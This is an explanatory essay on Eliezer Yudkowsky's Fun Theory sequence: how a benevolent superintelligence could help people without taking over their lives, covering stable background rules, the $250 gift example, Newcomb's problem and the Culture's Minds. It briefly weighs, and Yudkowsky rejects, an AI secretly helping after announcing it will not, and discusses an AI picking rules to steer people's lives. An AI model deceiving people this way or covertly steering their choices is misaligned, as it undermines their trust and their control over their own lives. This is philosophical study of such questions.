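# Yudkowsky's Fun Theory and the Idea of a Superintelligence as Stable Background Rules

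## The design problem and how the posts are arranged

Fun Theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's study of what makes a life worth living once danger and want are gone. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it in a series of posts on the group blog Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum, the blog launched in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. The series began on 17 December 2008 and ended with two summaries on 25 and 26 January 2009. In March 2009, Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong and moved his old posts there.

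Yudkowsky wrote for readers who already knew his vocabulary. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at predicting and steering the world. Friendly AI is his name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people and remain good as it improves itself. The capital F marks "Friendly" as a technical term. Yudkowsky explains it as "benevolent" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and a Friendly AI need not have a warm manner.

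In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky defines optimization as "the ability to squeeze the future into regions high in your preference ordering". If you ranked every way the future could go from best to worst, optimizing would mean acting so that the real future lands near the top. The narrower the band an agent can reliably hit, the stronger an optimizer it is. A person looking for a better job optimizes loosely, but a superintelligence could hit a very narrow band, for itself or on someone else's behalf.

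The other two terms describe the goal. A eutopia is a world that really is better to live in, unlike a utopia that only sounds good. Something is eudaimonic if it contributes to a life that goes well as a whole, and not only to pleasant feelings. In Yudkowsky's view, someone kept in constant bliss by an electrode in the brain has plenty of pleasant feelings but not a good life.

### Orwell's complaint and the machine that does everything

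George Orwell gave the classic account of why descriptions of perfect worlds fail in an essay for the weekly *Tribune*, published under the name John Freeman (1943). LessWrong's *Fun theory* quotes his remark that the Christian Heaven "would attract nobody". He observed that writers either call it indescribable or fall back on gold, precious stones and endless hymns. He thought secular authors did little better. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* quotes him on the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, who are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". Orwell found that the citizens of William Morris's *News from Nowhere* do not sound happy either, while Dickens's poor Cratchit family do. He attributed the difference to contrast. The Cratchits enjoy their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat.

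If Orwell was right that enjoyment depends on contrast, the problem with utopias is not just bad writing, because a world without hunger has removed what made dinner good. Yudkowsky agrees that fictional utopias are unappealing but resists the conclusion that a real one would be too. He argues that people picture the moment of hearing good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") when they should picture an ordinary day ten years later. Authors also write to reassure readers or to show how neatly their politics would work, whereas he thinks a better world would disturb a visitor from our time because it was better, though he cautions that most disturbing things are not improvements.

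Yudkowsky's answer on contrast itself is more tentative. *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by the wiki editors PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, summarizes a post on pain and storytelling in which he argues that pleasure probably keeps its meaning without pain, since the two run on different neural systems. This does not fully answer Orwell's argument, because the Cratchits' pleasure depends on scarcity. A person in a world of plenty could still feel pleasure but find that dinner mattered less.

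LessWrong gives two versions of the fear that technology will make life dull. In the first, enhanced minds might find every known challenge boring, so the worry is whether the universe holds enough that is worth doing. In the second, machines might take care of every need and leave no challenge to face. A superintelligence raises the further problem of who does what is worth doing, since even an endless supply of hard problems would not help people whose AI solved them all first.

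Having the AI stand back does not solve the problem either. In a post published just before the series, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could use unlimited power without becoming, in the words of LessWrong's summary, "a malevolent deity, in the Epicurean sense". An old argument, traditionally credited to Epicurus, holds that a god who could prevent evil but chooses not to is malevolent. An AI that could cure a disease but held off so that people might learn self-reliance would face the same charge. The design problem is to find a form of help that removes the suffering nobody would miss and still leaves people in control of their own lives.

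### What the theory is for

In *The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, Yudkowsky (2009) explained why he spent weeks on the question. The first reason is morale, since people who cannot imagine a future anyone would want to live in may stop working towards one. A related reason is that critics of life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive objection. "Wouldn't you get bored?" usually goes unanswered because the person asking assumes the answer is obvious. Yudkowsky treats it as a real question that might have a surprising answer.

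He also offers the theory as a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. Defenders of religion often argue that a world without hardship would lack freedom, personal responsibility and self-reliance. Yudkowsky agrees that these goods matter but replies that our world is flawed even by those standards, so a benevolent designer who cared about them would have built a different one. He makes this argument in the guide post, whose opening the wiki editor PeerInfinity copied to LessWrong. It is a good reply because it uses the believer's own premises, but if a finished theory showed that no change would improve the world, it would support the religious side. Yudkowsky also applies the test to the afterlife, arguing that religious heavens show the same biases that spoil secular utopias.

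The last use concerns AI. Working through the details shows how many separate things go into a good life, and therefore how little of it would survive if a powerful AI pursued almost any goal other than the right one. Yudkowsky's example is boredom. People want to tire of replaying one level of a video game but not of breathing. They also don't count the same level in different colours as a new one. A machine that maximized expected enjoyment in the simplest way would instead find the best level so far, play it over and over, and occasionally sample another in case it scored higher. Nobody would think to write the human pattern of boredom into a machine's goals without first noticing how odd it is.

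The guide rests all its arguments on whether, on reflection, this is what you would want for yourself and others. A reader who thinks it over and still prefers the electrode has not made a mistake that Yudkowsky can point to. The preference also has defenders. In his review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander reports that Bostrom advises against reflexively dismissing safe, permanent bliss, because disgust at the idea comes from tawdry approximations such as drugs.

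### The 2002 forerunner

Yudkowsky had made an earlier attempt in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an essay about life after the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. He wanted only to identify one kind of fun that never runs out and that people could accept on reflection. One is enough to refute the claim that boredom is inevitable, because that claim implies that no such fun exists. The requirement that people could accept it rules out stimulating the pleasure centre directly. It also rules out deleting the capacity for boredom so that a person could happily carve table legs for a thousand years.

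Yudkowsky's candidate is solving complex, novel problems that break down into smaller ones. A Rubik's Cube is a deep puzzle for someone who has never seen one, but after they solve it, it is at best relaxing. A smarter mind generalizes faster, so it may see a four-dimensional cube as the same puzzle again. It tires of any given problem sooner, but it can also understand problems that were beyond it before. Yudkowsky points to the step from ape to human, which opened up a far larger range of challenges. To keep the work from feeling abstract, he would attach emotional rewards to the subtasks as well as the final goal, much as people enjoy chewing and tasting food and not only taking in calories.

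A mind that can inspect its own workings poses another problem, because all thought looks mechanical and repetitive at the lowest level. Yudkowsky thinks boredom should not apply at that level. This is close to the cheat he rules out elsewhere, but he defends it by arguing that the brain's visual cortex does not get bored with processing images either.

The argument is weakest on how fast the space of enjoyable problems grows. Yudkowsky conjectured that it grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to prove it. In the later series he drew on the Busy Beaver numbers, which give the longest that any computer program of a given size can run before it halts. No general method can compute them all, and Yudkowsky took the sequence to be an endless supply of insights that do not reduce to one another. This shows that mathematics will not run out, but not that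 anyone would enjoy it forever.

The rate matters because, as he calculated in January 2009, a mind that needs exponentially more resources to keep its life improving would use up even a galaxy in some thousands of years. At a growth rate of one per cent a year, for instance, a mind would outgrow a supply 10^60 times its starting size in about 14,000 years. Endless fun therefore requires value to rise quickly enough as a mind grows, and neither the essay nor the series establishes that it does.

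### The twenty-six posts

*The Fun Theory Sequence*, a page on LessWrong's old wiki, lists 26 posts, from *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* to *Higher Purpose*. Some posts are listed out of publication order. For example, *Free to Optimize*, from 2 January, comes before two posts from 25 December. The posts fall into roughly six groups by subject, though several would fit in more than one.

| Question | Posts |
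|---|---|
| What keeps life from going stale? | *High Challenge*, *Complex Novelty*, *Continuous Improvement*, *Sensual Experience*, *In Praise of Boredom*, *Emotional Involvement* |
| How much should people do for themselves? | *Living By Your Own Strength*, *Free to Optimize*, *Harmful Options*, *Devil's Offers* |
| How can people live beside far stronger minds? | *Nonperson Predicates*, *Amputation of Destiny* |
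| What do people need from one another? | *Dunbar's Function*, *Sympathetic Minds*, *Interpersonal Entanglement*, *Failed Utopia #4-2*, *Higher Purpose* |
| How far should people change their own minds? | *Growing Up is Hard*, *Changing Emotions*, *Serious Stories* |
| How should anyone picture a good future? | *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, *The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, *Seduced by Imagination*, *Eutopia is Scary*, *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, *Building Weirdtopia* |

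The posts on challenge and novelty continue the 2002 essay, but Yudkowsky now adds that people value how they reach a result as well as the result itself, so two lives that end in the same place can differ in worth. The self-reliance posts follow from this claim, because if how people reach a result matters, a tool nobody understands or an easy way out that is always available can make a person's life worse even if it makes it more convenient.

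The posts about other people discuss why living among billions is emotionally hard when our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, and why Yudkowsky objects to replacing human partners with perfect artificial ones. The posts on changing minds urge caution, because each part of the brain depends on the other parts behaving as usual. The last group is partly advice on method. One of its posts, *Building Weirdtopia*, asked readers to invent worlds that were arguably better and also strange. PeerInfinity and colleagues report that, judging from the comments, the exercise mostly failed.

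Only a few posts concern how the AI itself should behave. *Free to Optimize* discusses how it should help people. In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence helps people by offering them dangerous temptations they would never otherwise have met, and *Harmful Options* explains the psychology behind that doubt. *Amputation of Destiny* is about the AI's place in the story. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, the lion Aslan does the real work and reduces the children to hangers-on, and Yudkowsky wants to keep superintelligences off the human playing field.

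*Nonperson Predicates* warns that an AI that predicts people by modelling them in detail might create conscious models and then delete them. Yudkowsky asks for a test that never classifies a conscious model as unconscious, even if it sometimes classifies an unconscious one as conscious. Two companion posts that the wiki list leaves out, *Nonsentient Optimizers* and *Can't Unbirth a Child*, extend the concern to the AI itself. Yudkowsky would prefer to build an AI that is not a person, because nobody can undo the creation of a person.

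### Two summaries for two kinds of reader

Yudkowsky's guide, "The Fun Theory Sequence", has the same title as the wiki page and appeared on 25 January 2009. It explains what the theory is for, then summarizes the reasoning of each post, grouped by topic. *31 Laws of Fun* followed a day later. Yudkowsky wrote it for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live, and he left out the background theory. LessWrong estimates a reading time of 13 minutes for the guide and 8 for the laws.

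The guide and the laws treat the opening post differently. In the guide, Yudkowsky describes a bias toward imagining a single moment of good news. In the matching law, he tells readers to think of a typical day in the life of someone who has been adapting to Utopia for a while.

Yudkowsky changed his mind when he decided to write for authors. In 2002 he had told them that present-day readers could not enjoy a story set after the Singularity, because human emotions evolved for a hostile universe. Addressing the laws to authors also makes them harder to use as a standard for real worlds, since some apply only to storytelling. For example, Yudkowsky leaves open whether a real civilization should abolish pain entirely, but rules it out for fiction.

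Condensing the posts into laws loses the most where the reasoning was hardest. In the law based on *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky takes a couple of sentences to recommend stable rules that are the same for everyone, and leaves out the argument about what it takes for a person's choices to make a difference.

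## Choosing how the AI should help: stable rules or personal assistance

Yudkowsky's main answer to the problem of help is in *Free to Optimize*, which begins with the legal doctrine of stare decisis. Under this doctrine, judges follow earlier decisions even where they might decide otherwise. Yudkowsky had an Orthodox Jewish education and resented the idea that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, so he assumed the doctrine rested on the same reverence for the past. He thought that later judges know more than earlier ones, and that nobody would want engineers to treat old designs as binding.

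He changed his mind when he learned that the standard reason for following precedent is to keep the law predictable. People can sign contracts and plan ahead only if they know how a court will treat their actions. On this account, a judge gives people an environment steady enough for them to pursue their own best results, whereas an engineer tries to produce the best result. One commenter noted that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued for equal and predictable law.

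Another commenter added that a judge whose ruling will bind others has a reason to write a good rule rather than just favour the more sympathetic party. If a good person drives carelessly and hits someone loathsome who was being careful, the good person has to pay. A less friendly commenter said that consistency also makes the system repeat its mistakes. An AI that limited itself to rules would face the same trade-off, with far more at stake.

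### How help can harm

In Yudkowsky's terms, you are being helped when a second agent steers your future in roughly the direction you are steering it yourself. A human helper cannot steer very precisely, so you still have plenty to do, but a superintelligence might leave you with nothing to do. The closest human comparison is between parents and children. Parents cannot predict the future or manipulate a child in fine detail, yet some help so much that their children never become strong. A child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has things to do but does not need to do them. Yudkowsky adds that not every such child ends up weak, since genes matter as well as upbringing.

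This leads him to warn that strong help can cut the link between what you choose and what you get, and that help that you believe is reliable can take away the pressure to use your own strength.

Because the loss of effort depends on what people believe, the AI could lie by announcing that it will not help, then helping anyway when things go badly. Yudkowsky jokes that this did not work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, the successive heads of the US central bank in the years up to the financial crisis. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but his deeper objection is that people want some things to be true and not merely to seem true, and an AI that respected people's preferences would have to respect this one. Someone who wants to steer their own life wants to really steer it, just as someone in love wants a real partner and not a convincing puppet.

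The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this in the comments, asking whether two people in identical brain states could really be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky replied that they could, because Fun Theory is about what is worth having, not the neurology of happiness. The disagreement matters for the AI's design because anyone who thinks only experiences count has little reason to object to secret help.

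The AI could instead alter people so that they keep trying even when they know help will come. Yudkowsky prefers to look first at changing the environment. He does not want to stay the same person forever, but he thinks changing minds raises harder issues and that people might want to go slowly. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he warns that anyone who imagines tampering with minds is going beyond what they can actually imagine.

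### The $250 gift

An example shows how help can break the link between your choices and their outcomes. A very powerful AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and you earn the rest. Yudkowsky asks how far you have lived by your own strength.

He gives two answers in a dialogue. On a dollar-counting view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed the other 0.025 per cent. On a policy view, your work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done no work.

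The dialogue then compares this AI with two others, one that gives a flat million and one that aims at an exact total.

| The AI's policy | Total if you work | Total if you idle | What your work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $999,750 earned + $250 gift = $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 gift | $0 |
| Give you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $999,750 earned + $1,000,000 gift = $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 gift | $999,750 |
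| Bring you to exactly $1,999,750 | $999,750 earned + $1,000,000 gift = $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 gift | $0 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up, but it is the only policy under which you end up richer by working. In Yudkowsky's words, "The second AI helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less." An AI that aimed at exactly $1,999,750 would give a working person the same million, but their work would add nothing, because the AI would have made up any shortfall.

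A good reply in defense of the dollar-counting view is that the total does depend on whether you work. The AI gives you $250 and leaves, so if you then do nothing, you end up with only $250.

Yudkowsky answers this with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An extremely reliable predictor sets two boxes in front of you. One visibly holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, or nothing if it expected you to take both. Two-boxers argue that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. One-boxers point out that people who take only the closed box get the million, and they reason as if their decision settles what the predictor foresaw. The policy view uses the one-boxers' reasoning. If you were going to idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the million at the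 start. An idler could have just $250 only if the AI had forecast wrongly.

The puzzle arises only because the AI pays in advance. If it instead waited until the end of the year and then made up the shortfall, a case Yudkowsky does not discuss, two-boxers would also have to agree that working adds nothing to the total. So a reader can reject his approach to Newcomb's problem and still accept much of what he says about help.

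The argument also holds if physics determines the future. People are part of physics, so when your decisions determine the future, physics does too. The problem arises when another agent looks over the alternatives before you do and picks the result.

This preference is hard for a Friendly AI to satisfy, because the AI would have to care about how it reached a decision as well as what it did. You might accept $250 from an AI that had no more to give, or had forecast your life in less detail, and still object to the same $250 from an AI aiming at a target. Yudkowsky accepts this. He would not care how cancer was cured, or whether he or the AI cured it, but he thinks that in living a life the journey matters too. One commenter suggested putting the preference more clearly by asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Another added that the difference in outcomes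 should be proportional to the difference in your actions. With either version, you can identify the same policy in the table without looking inside the AI.

Other commenters were not persuaded. One argued that the future still depends on you under the top-up, because you decide whether to earn your wealth or live idly on a gift. The commenter doubted that someone who cared so little about how they became wealthy would care so much about how the AI chose its gift. The top-up does fix only the total, but people who work for money usually want the work to affect how much they have.

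The post has little evidence on how widely people share this preference. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that organisms, other things being equal, would rather reward themselves than receive rewards from a caretaker, but warns that it may be bogus or that the source may have misremembered it. A commenter suggested that the aversion evolved because most agents able to manipulate our ancestors were selfish, and people who did not resist would have ended up as slave labour. If so, one could ask whether the aversion makes sense towards a benevolent AI. The line "My utility function is not up for grabs" in the dialogue is already a reply to this kind of challenge.

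Yudkowsky does not mention that the flat gift may make people less willing to make an effort, even though it preserves the link between effort and result. An unconditional million is a small trust fund, the kind of help he thought could weaken the children of rich parents.

### Prayer and gravity

Yudkowsky argues that people would pray to anything in the world that resembled a god, since they pray even without one. But nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane, because people understand how gravity works and know that it does not adapt to anyone's needs. Instead, they learn to use it for their own purposes. He therefore proposes that an AI might help by giving people a world with improved rules, stable and understandable enough for them to shape their own futures together, and otherwise not meddling.

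The version in *31 Laws of Fun* adds that all of the AI's help has to come from its initial choice of rules, without "any optimization pressure applied to individual lives". This choice is very important because the AI will not make up for a bad rule by quietly helping the people that rule hurts.

Yudkowsky says that the proposal may or may not be the best way of helping. He regards it as a lower bound, meaning that any other solution people adopt should be at least as good, unless the proposal has some terrible flaw that he has missed. He knows of no other kind of help that would do people less harm, though he admits that his imagination is limited. To refute him, a critic would have to show that the proposal is worse than it looks, since he already allows that a better form of help may exist.

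Like the flat gift in the money example, better rules improve everyone's position without adjusting to what each person does, so people's choices still make a difference. They may also share the gift's weakness. One commenter expected to lose all motivation to work after finding out that the AI had made life under its rules easier than independent life.

### Rules for human affairs

The improvements that people want may not be as simple as the law of gravity. A commenter argued that they mostly concern high-level matters, such as injury or fairness, that have no simple physical description. Rules about such matters might be complex enough to require an intelligence behind them. An alien mind, even if fairly friendly, would then effectively control the world people live in. The commenter thought it might be better if that mind at least seemed like a person, because human brains are built to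 reason about people.

In a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky compares such rules to judges. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, if complexity means the length of the shortest program that would produce each. Yet people find judges easier to predict because they can think similar thoughts themselves. This is the kind of predictability that matters for the proposal. He adds that a world with smarter-than-human gods meddling in it would be less predictable even in this sense.

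The commenter answered that people could at least understand a god with human-like motives, but might not understand rules from an alien mind. Another reply argued that people need to understand only the rules, not the AI's reasoning behind them, and that a mind that understands humans can make sure people understand the rules.

This reply works better for writing rules than for applying them. "Nobody may injure anyone" is easy to understand, but someone still has to decide whether a boxing match or risky surgery breaks the rule. The comparison to a judge suggests that the AI should decide such cases as a human would, but humans often disagree about them.

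Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems fail because nobody can know all the regulations, let alone plan around them. He suggests a constitutional rule that one person must be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night and taking regular breaks. The comments show how hard this would be. One person proposed an income tax that would take about a page, mostly a list of rates. Another worried that it might apply each rate to a person's whole income, so that someone who reached $40,000 by earning one more dollar would owe $2,000 more. A third thought that any tax system people would like to live under would take well over several dozen pages, since the law also has to define income and decide whether to tax corporations.

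Simpler rules could give the AI behind them more discretion, because a short rule leaves more to whoever interprets it. This could happen even though an AI might draft better rules than a legislature.

### Foresight and power

Even if the rules are clear, an AI that can foresee what everyone would do under each possible set could pick the set that leads to the lives it prefers. One commenter worried that the AI would still be "the determiner of our actions". Another wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [Friendly AI] dreams up".

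The post does not answer this directly, and the money example makes the problem worse. An AI that gives you a million dollars because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750 seems to leave you alone, but it has already decided the result. Rules that an AI chose for their exact results would fail Yudkowsky's test in the same way.

Two other points, which the post does not raise, weaken the objection. One set of rules has to serve everyone, so the AI cannot adjust it to steer your life without changing other people's lives too. Your choices would also rarely affect which rules the AI picked. If you had chosen differently, you would probably have lived under the same rules but got a different result, which the top-up prevented. The AI could go further and choose rules for their general effects, without forecasting individual lives. But it also has to check that the rules do not lead to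 disaster, and looking ahead less would limit how much it can check.

Even then, the AI would presumably keep the power to change the rules. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that such power is enough to make people unfree. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without answering to the other's interests, even if it never interferes. Citizens can be free under a powerful government because they can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

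On this view, people would remain free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. Fixing the AI's motives would also risk locking in a mistaken idea of those interests.

The philosopher Morgan Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) by applying the same argument to God. Even a God who never intervened in the world could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove such a God from power. Anyone who accepts the argument against a friendly superintelligence should therefore also hope that God does not exist. People who would like God to exist must reject one of the argument's premises.

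The reply doesn't work against someone who is happy to do without God. But a God who could intervene and never does is very close to Yudkowsky's maker of rules. The analogy with gravity fails for both, because either could decide to make an exception. People could rely on the AI's rules as they rely on gravity only if the AI gave up the ability to change them.

### When the rules allow a disaster

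An AI that gave up that ability would have to let the rules run even when they led to something terrible. Yudkowsky described such a world in an earlier post, *Beyond the Reach of God*. He imagines a simulated universe like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Each state follows from the one before, and nothing checks whether the result is fair. If the rules produce a tyrant who tortures innocent people for fun, nobody steps in, because the rules contain nothing about torture or innocence. Yudkowsky argues that we already live in a universe like this, where physical laws apply regardless of whom they hurt, which makes gravity easy to plan around but also makes nature cruel.

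In the same post he considers how much a benevolent power would do. If someone claimed to have built a benevolent superintelligence and it ignored his request for a banana, that would not disprove the claim. When he believed in God as a child, he did not expect God to fetch him lemonade from the refrigerator. But he did expect God to step in once things became horrible enough, just as loving parents who want a self-reliant child will still pull a toddler out of the path of a car.

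Yudkowsky ends by hoping that people might add "guardrails" and "padding" to the world. They cannot change the laws of physics, but they might arrange things so that a child can burn a finger but never be killed by a car. This protection could follow a rule. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* preferred fixed welfare payments, with known amounts and conditions, to an official who decides what each person deserves or tries to improve them. If everyone in the same circumstances is rescued, nobody has to pray for rescue. But something would still have to recognize those circumstances, so the difficulty of applying simple rules to human affairs remains.

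Yudkowsky does not apply the money example to rescue, but it suggests how much freedom a guarantee would take away. The promise of $1,000,000 made work pointless for someone who would have earned slightly less. Someone able to earn $2,000,000 would get no top-up, but would still end up with twice as much as they would have without working. A guarantee removes the link between choice and outcome only below the guaranteed level. If the AI prevented only death and torture, people would lose the power to ruin themselves completely but keep control of most other things. A higher guarantee would protect people from more harms but leave them fewer decisions that matter.

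Yudkowsky does not say where to draw the line, and remarks that even a child can imagine arguing over it. One commenter wanted people to be able to leave sometimes and rest in an easier habitat, because they can despair when the game is too painful. That would set the guaranteed minimum well above survival.

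## Checking the world that results: what the 31 Laws demand

Stable, equal rules can still produce a bad world. If the rules gave everyone the same comfortable income and nothing to do, the AI would not be meddling, but few people would enjoy living there. *31 Laws of Fun* can help check the result. Yudkowsky addressed the laws to authors, but most are easy to rephrase as questions about any proposed future, such as whether its people grow stronger over time.

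### An ordinary day

The checks on daily life start with work. Making a video game easier does not always improve it, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of life. A good world would clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges. People also need novelty, and those who generalize quickly need more of it. People should become smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but slowly enough to get used to their new intelligence.

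The harm from a mistake should be proportionate to the mistake, so that a moment's inattention never disables anyone for life. Choices still need lasting consequences, because a series of great video games does not make a life story.

Yudkowsky also wants each individual's life to get better and better, which is hard to combine with rules that do not adapt to individuals. Fixed rules could make improvement likely for everyone but could not guarantee it, because some people will choose badly or have bad luck. An AI that guaranteed each person an improving life would have to make up the shortfall, as it did with the $250 gift.

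Another check is how much people do for themselves. Our ancestors strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people in futuristic utopias press buttons that do things they don't understand. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, Yudkowsky accepts that civilization now depends on specialists, but thinks that people with power to spare could spend their lives gaining new strengths. Commenters replied that our ancestors divided their labour too, and that buying a well-made tool leaves more time for what you want to do. Yudkowsky's law partly allows for this, since he asks only that people understand how to build their tools, but even that would rule out most of what people use today.

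### Aslan and the Minds

Yudkowsky gives the most attention to what happens when people share a world with something far more capable than they are. *Amputation of Destiny* begins with *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which Aslan defeats the White Witch, though four children supposedly do it with his help. Aslan had mustered an army before the children arrived, and the plot doesn't require them. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could then lead the armies themselves.

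He finds the same flaw in the Culture, the society in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Its citizens neither have nor need money, and they live in perfect health for about four hundred years. Superintelligences called Minds run the major ships and population centres. Citizens who want something ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it. They play very complicated games, but little they do has lasting consequences, and they do not grow into Minds themselves.

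The Culture's Minds sometimes use humans as pawns, so Yudkowsky imagines a science fiction fan who proposes laws against meddling with people without their consent. He replies that he objects more to the Minds' presence than to their meddling. If you would prefer to have the same health, wealth, freedom and technology with no Minds around, then the Minds are a drawback even when they behave perfectly. A law could stop a Mind from rearranging your life, but you would still know that it could do anything you were attempting, only better and faster. The fan objects that nobody could have the Culture's wealth without the Minds. Yudkowsky answers that this makes them a necessary evil.

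Yudkowsky sees two remedies. People could change their emotions to stop minding that they are unnecessary, or they could keep superintelligences off their playing field. He prefers the second for people who are already alive. He does not want to ban greater minds forever, since he expects humans to grow into them gradually and thinks humans might later decide to create new people who start out as Minds.

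But the AI that writes the background rules is itself a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky wants the first one to have no subjective experience. One reason is that nobody can undo the creation of a person. Another is that the existence of a sentient superintelligence might already mean that humanity has handed over its leading role, so he refuses to create one on his own authority. He doesn't want "to amputate someone else's destiny, and steal their main character status." He also suspects, though he admits to some confusion, that building an AI without personhood would be easier than devising his proposed test for conscious models.

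This is a good argument for caution, but an AI without experience could still make people feel useless. If a machine could finish someone's life's work in a second, learning that the machine feels nothing would be little comfort. Yudkowsky's design protects people by having the AI leave their work to them. The AI's lack of experience mainly ensures that nobody has created a rival person by accident.

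One commenter saw another way the problem could return. If people can grow into Minds, someone among six billion will want to do it "really really fast". That person would soon overshadow everyone else, even if the AI never did. The AI could set a speed limit, but the commenter thought it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others were not ready for it. A limit could apply equally to everyone, as a background rule should, but it would have to be low enough for the least ambitious to keep up, which would frustrate the people who most wanted to improve.

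Another commenter argued that the Culture's humans need the Minds for protection, because some people will always try to overturn a society that benefits everyone. Fixed rules could prevent some of these attempts, such as by making lethal violence physically impossible. But a clever usurper would look for gaps in the rules, and a guardian that responded to each new attempt would again be a participant in human affairs rather than part of the background rules.

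The same commenter thought that humans would stay useful through trade, since a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by specializing. A reply showed why this might fail when both sides use the same resources. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. Two Minds together can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the matter that sustains a human could instead sustain another Mind, keeping the human means giving up far more output than the human adds.

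### Whether people need to be needed

Banks took a different view of the same facts. In a 2010 email interview for a doctoral thesis on the Culture (Roberts, 2014), he said he probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much. People there make art because they enjoy it, not to prove their brilliance, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better. Yudkowsky would count this as being overshadowed, but Banks presents it as a release from having to impress anyone.

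Banks agreed that his citizens have an unmet need. In the novels, the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", so it goes out to help less advanced civilizations. He told Roberts that at its worst this help resembles a lady of the manor taking bread and sweetmeats to the villagers, though he thought it still better than nothing. Yudkowsky doesn't think good works can justify the Culture's way of life, because the Minds could do them better and faster, and at some point there would be nobody left to rescue. He argues that a life has to be worth living for its own sake, or else it needs to change.

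Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up the same problem and asks what people would do once technology could do everything for them. One of his answers is artificial purpose. People can adopt goals, or give one another goals, that require their own effort, such as running a marathon, which a machine can't do for them. This is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view of the Culture's games, but it meets his demand for lasting consequences only if the goals become part of people's relationships and shared history.

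### When more options make life worse

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argues that extra choices can hurt people, so an AI that stays off the playing field could still do harm by offering them. He accepts the standard argument that an ideally rational agent loses nothing from an extra option, because it can ignore any option it knows is worse than what it has. But an agent with limited computing power has to spend some of it evaluating each option. For example, if the only legal move in chess were the winning one, a single line of code could play perfectly.

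More options can also make people less happy for psychological reasons. In various experiments, losses hurt people about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equivalent gains pleased them. Choosing one dessert from a menu of fourteen means giving up thirteen, instead of the one you would give up from a menu of two. Options that differ in several ways can also make one another less appealing. A luxury car seems fine until you compare its speed with a Ferrari's and its mileage with a Prius's.

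The dessert argument is not conclusive, because a longer menu is also more likely to include something you love. The best-known evidence for the argument comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), who set up a jam-tasting stall in a grocery shop. When the stall displayed 24 jams, 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped, compared with 40 per cent when it displayed 6. But about 30 per cent of those who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with 3 per cent at the large one.

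Later research did not find such a large effect in general. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations covering about 7,200 participants to explain the variation. They found that large selections cause trouble when the options are complex, the decision is difficult or people are unsure what they want. So Yudkowsky's premise is false as a general rule, but it may hold for the choices a superintelligence could offer. Someone deciding how to redesign their own mind, for example, would face all three conditions.

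Yudkowsky also recalled an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests. The evidence for the underlying idea, that self-control uses up a limited supply of mental energy, has weakened too. A 2016 study by 23 laboratories tested it on about 2,100 people and found an effect close to zero.

His other argument does not depend on these experiments. He imagines a video game with a corridor, always visible from the corner of your eye, that bypasses every enemy and leads to the goal. Even if you never used it, every fight would feel less real. Commenters gave real examples. One played *Skyrim* on a hard setting and felt tempted to lower the difficulty after every painful battle. Another said the ventilation shafts in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* let players avoid almost every obstacle and undermined an otherwise well-designed game. These are anecdotes, and millions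 of people enjoy games with an easy mode, but the examples support Yudkowsky's point that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it.

### Loaded guns and difficult locks

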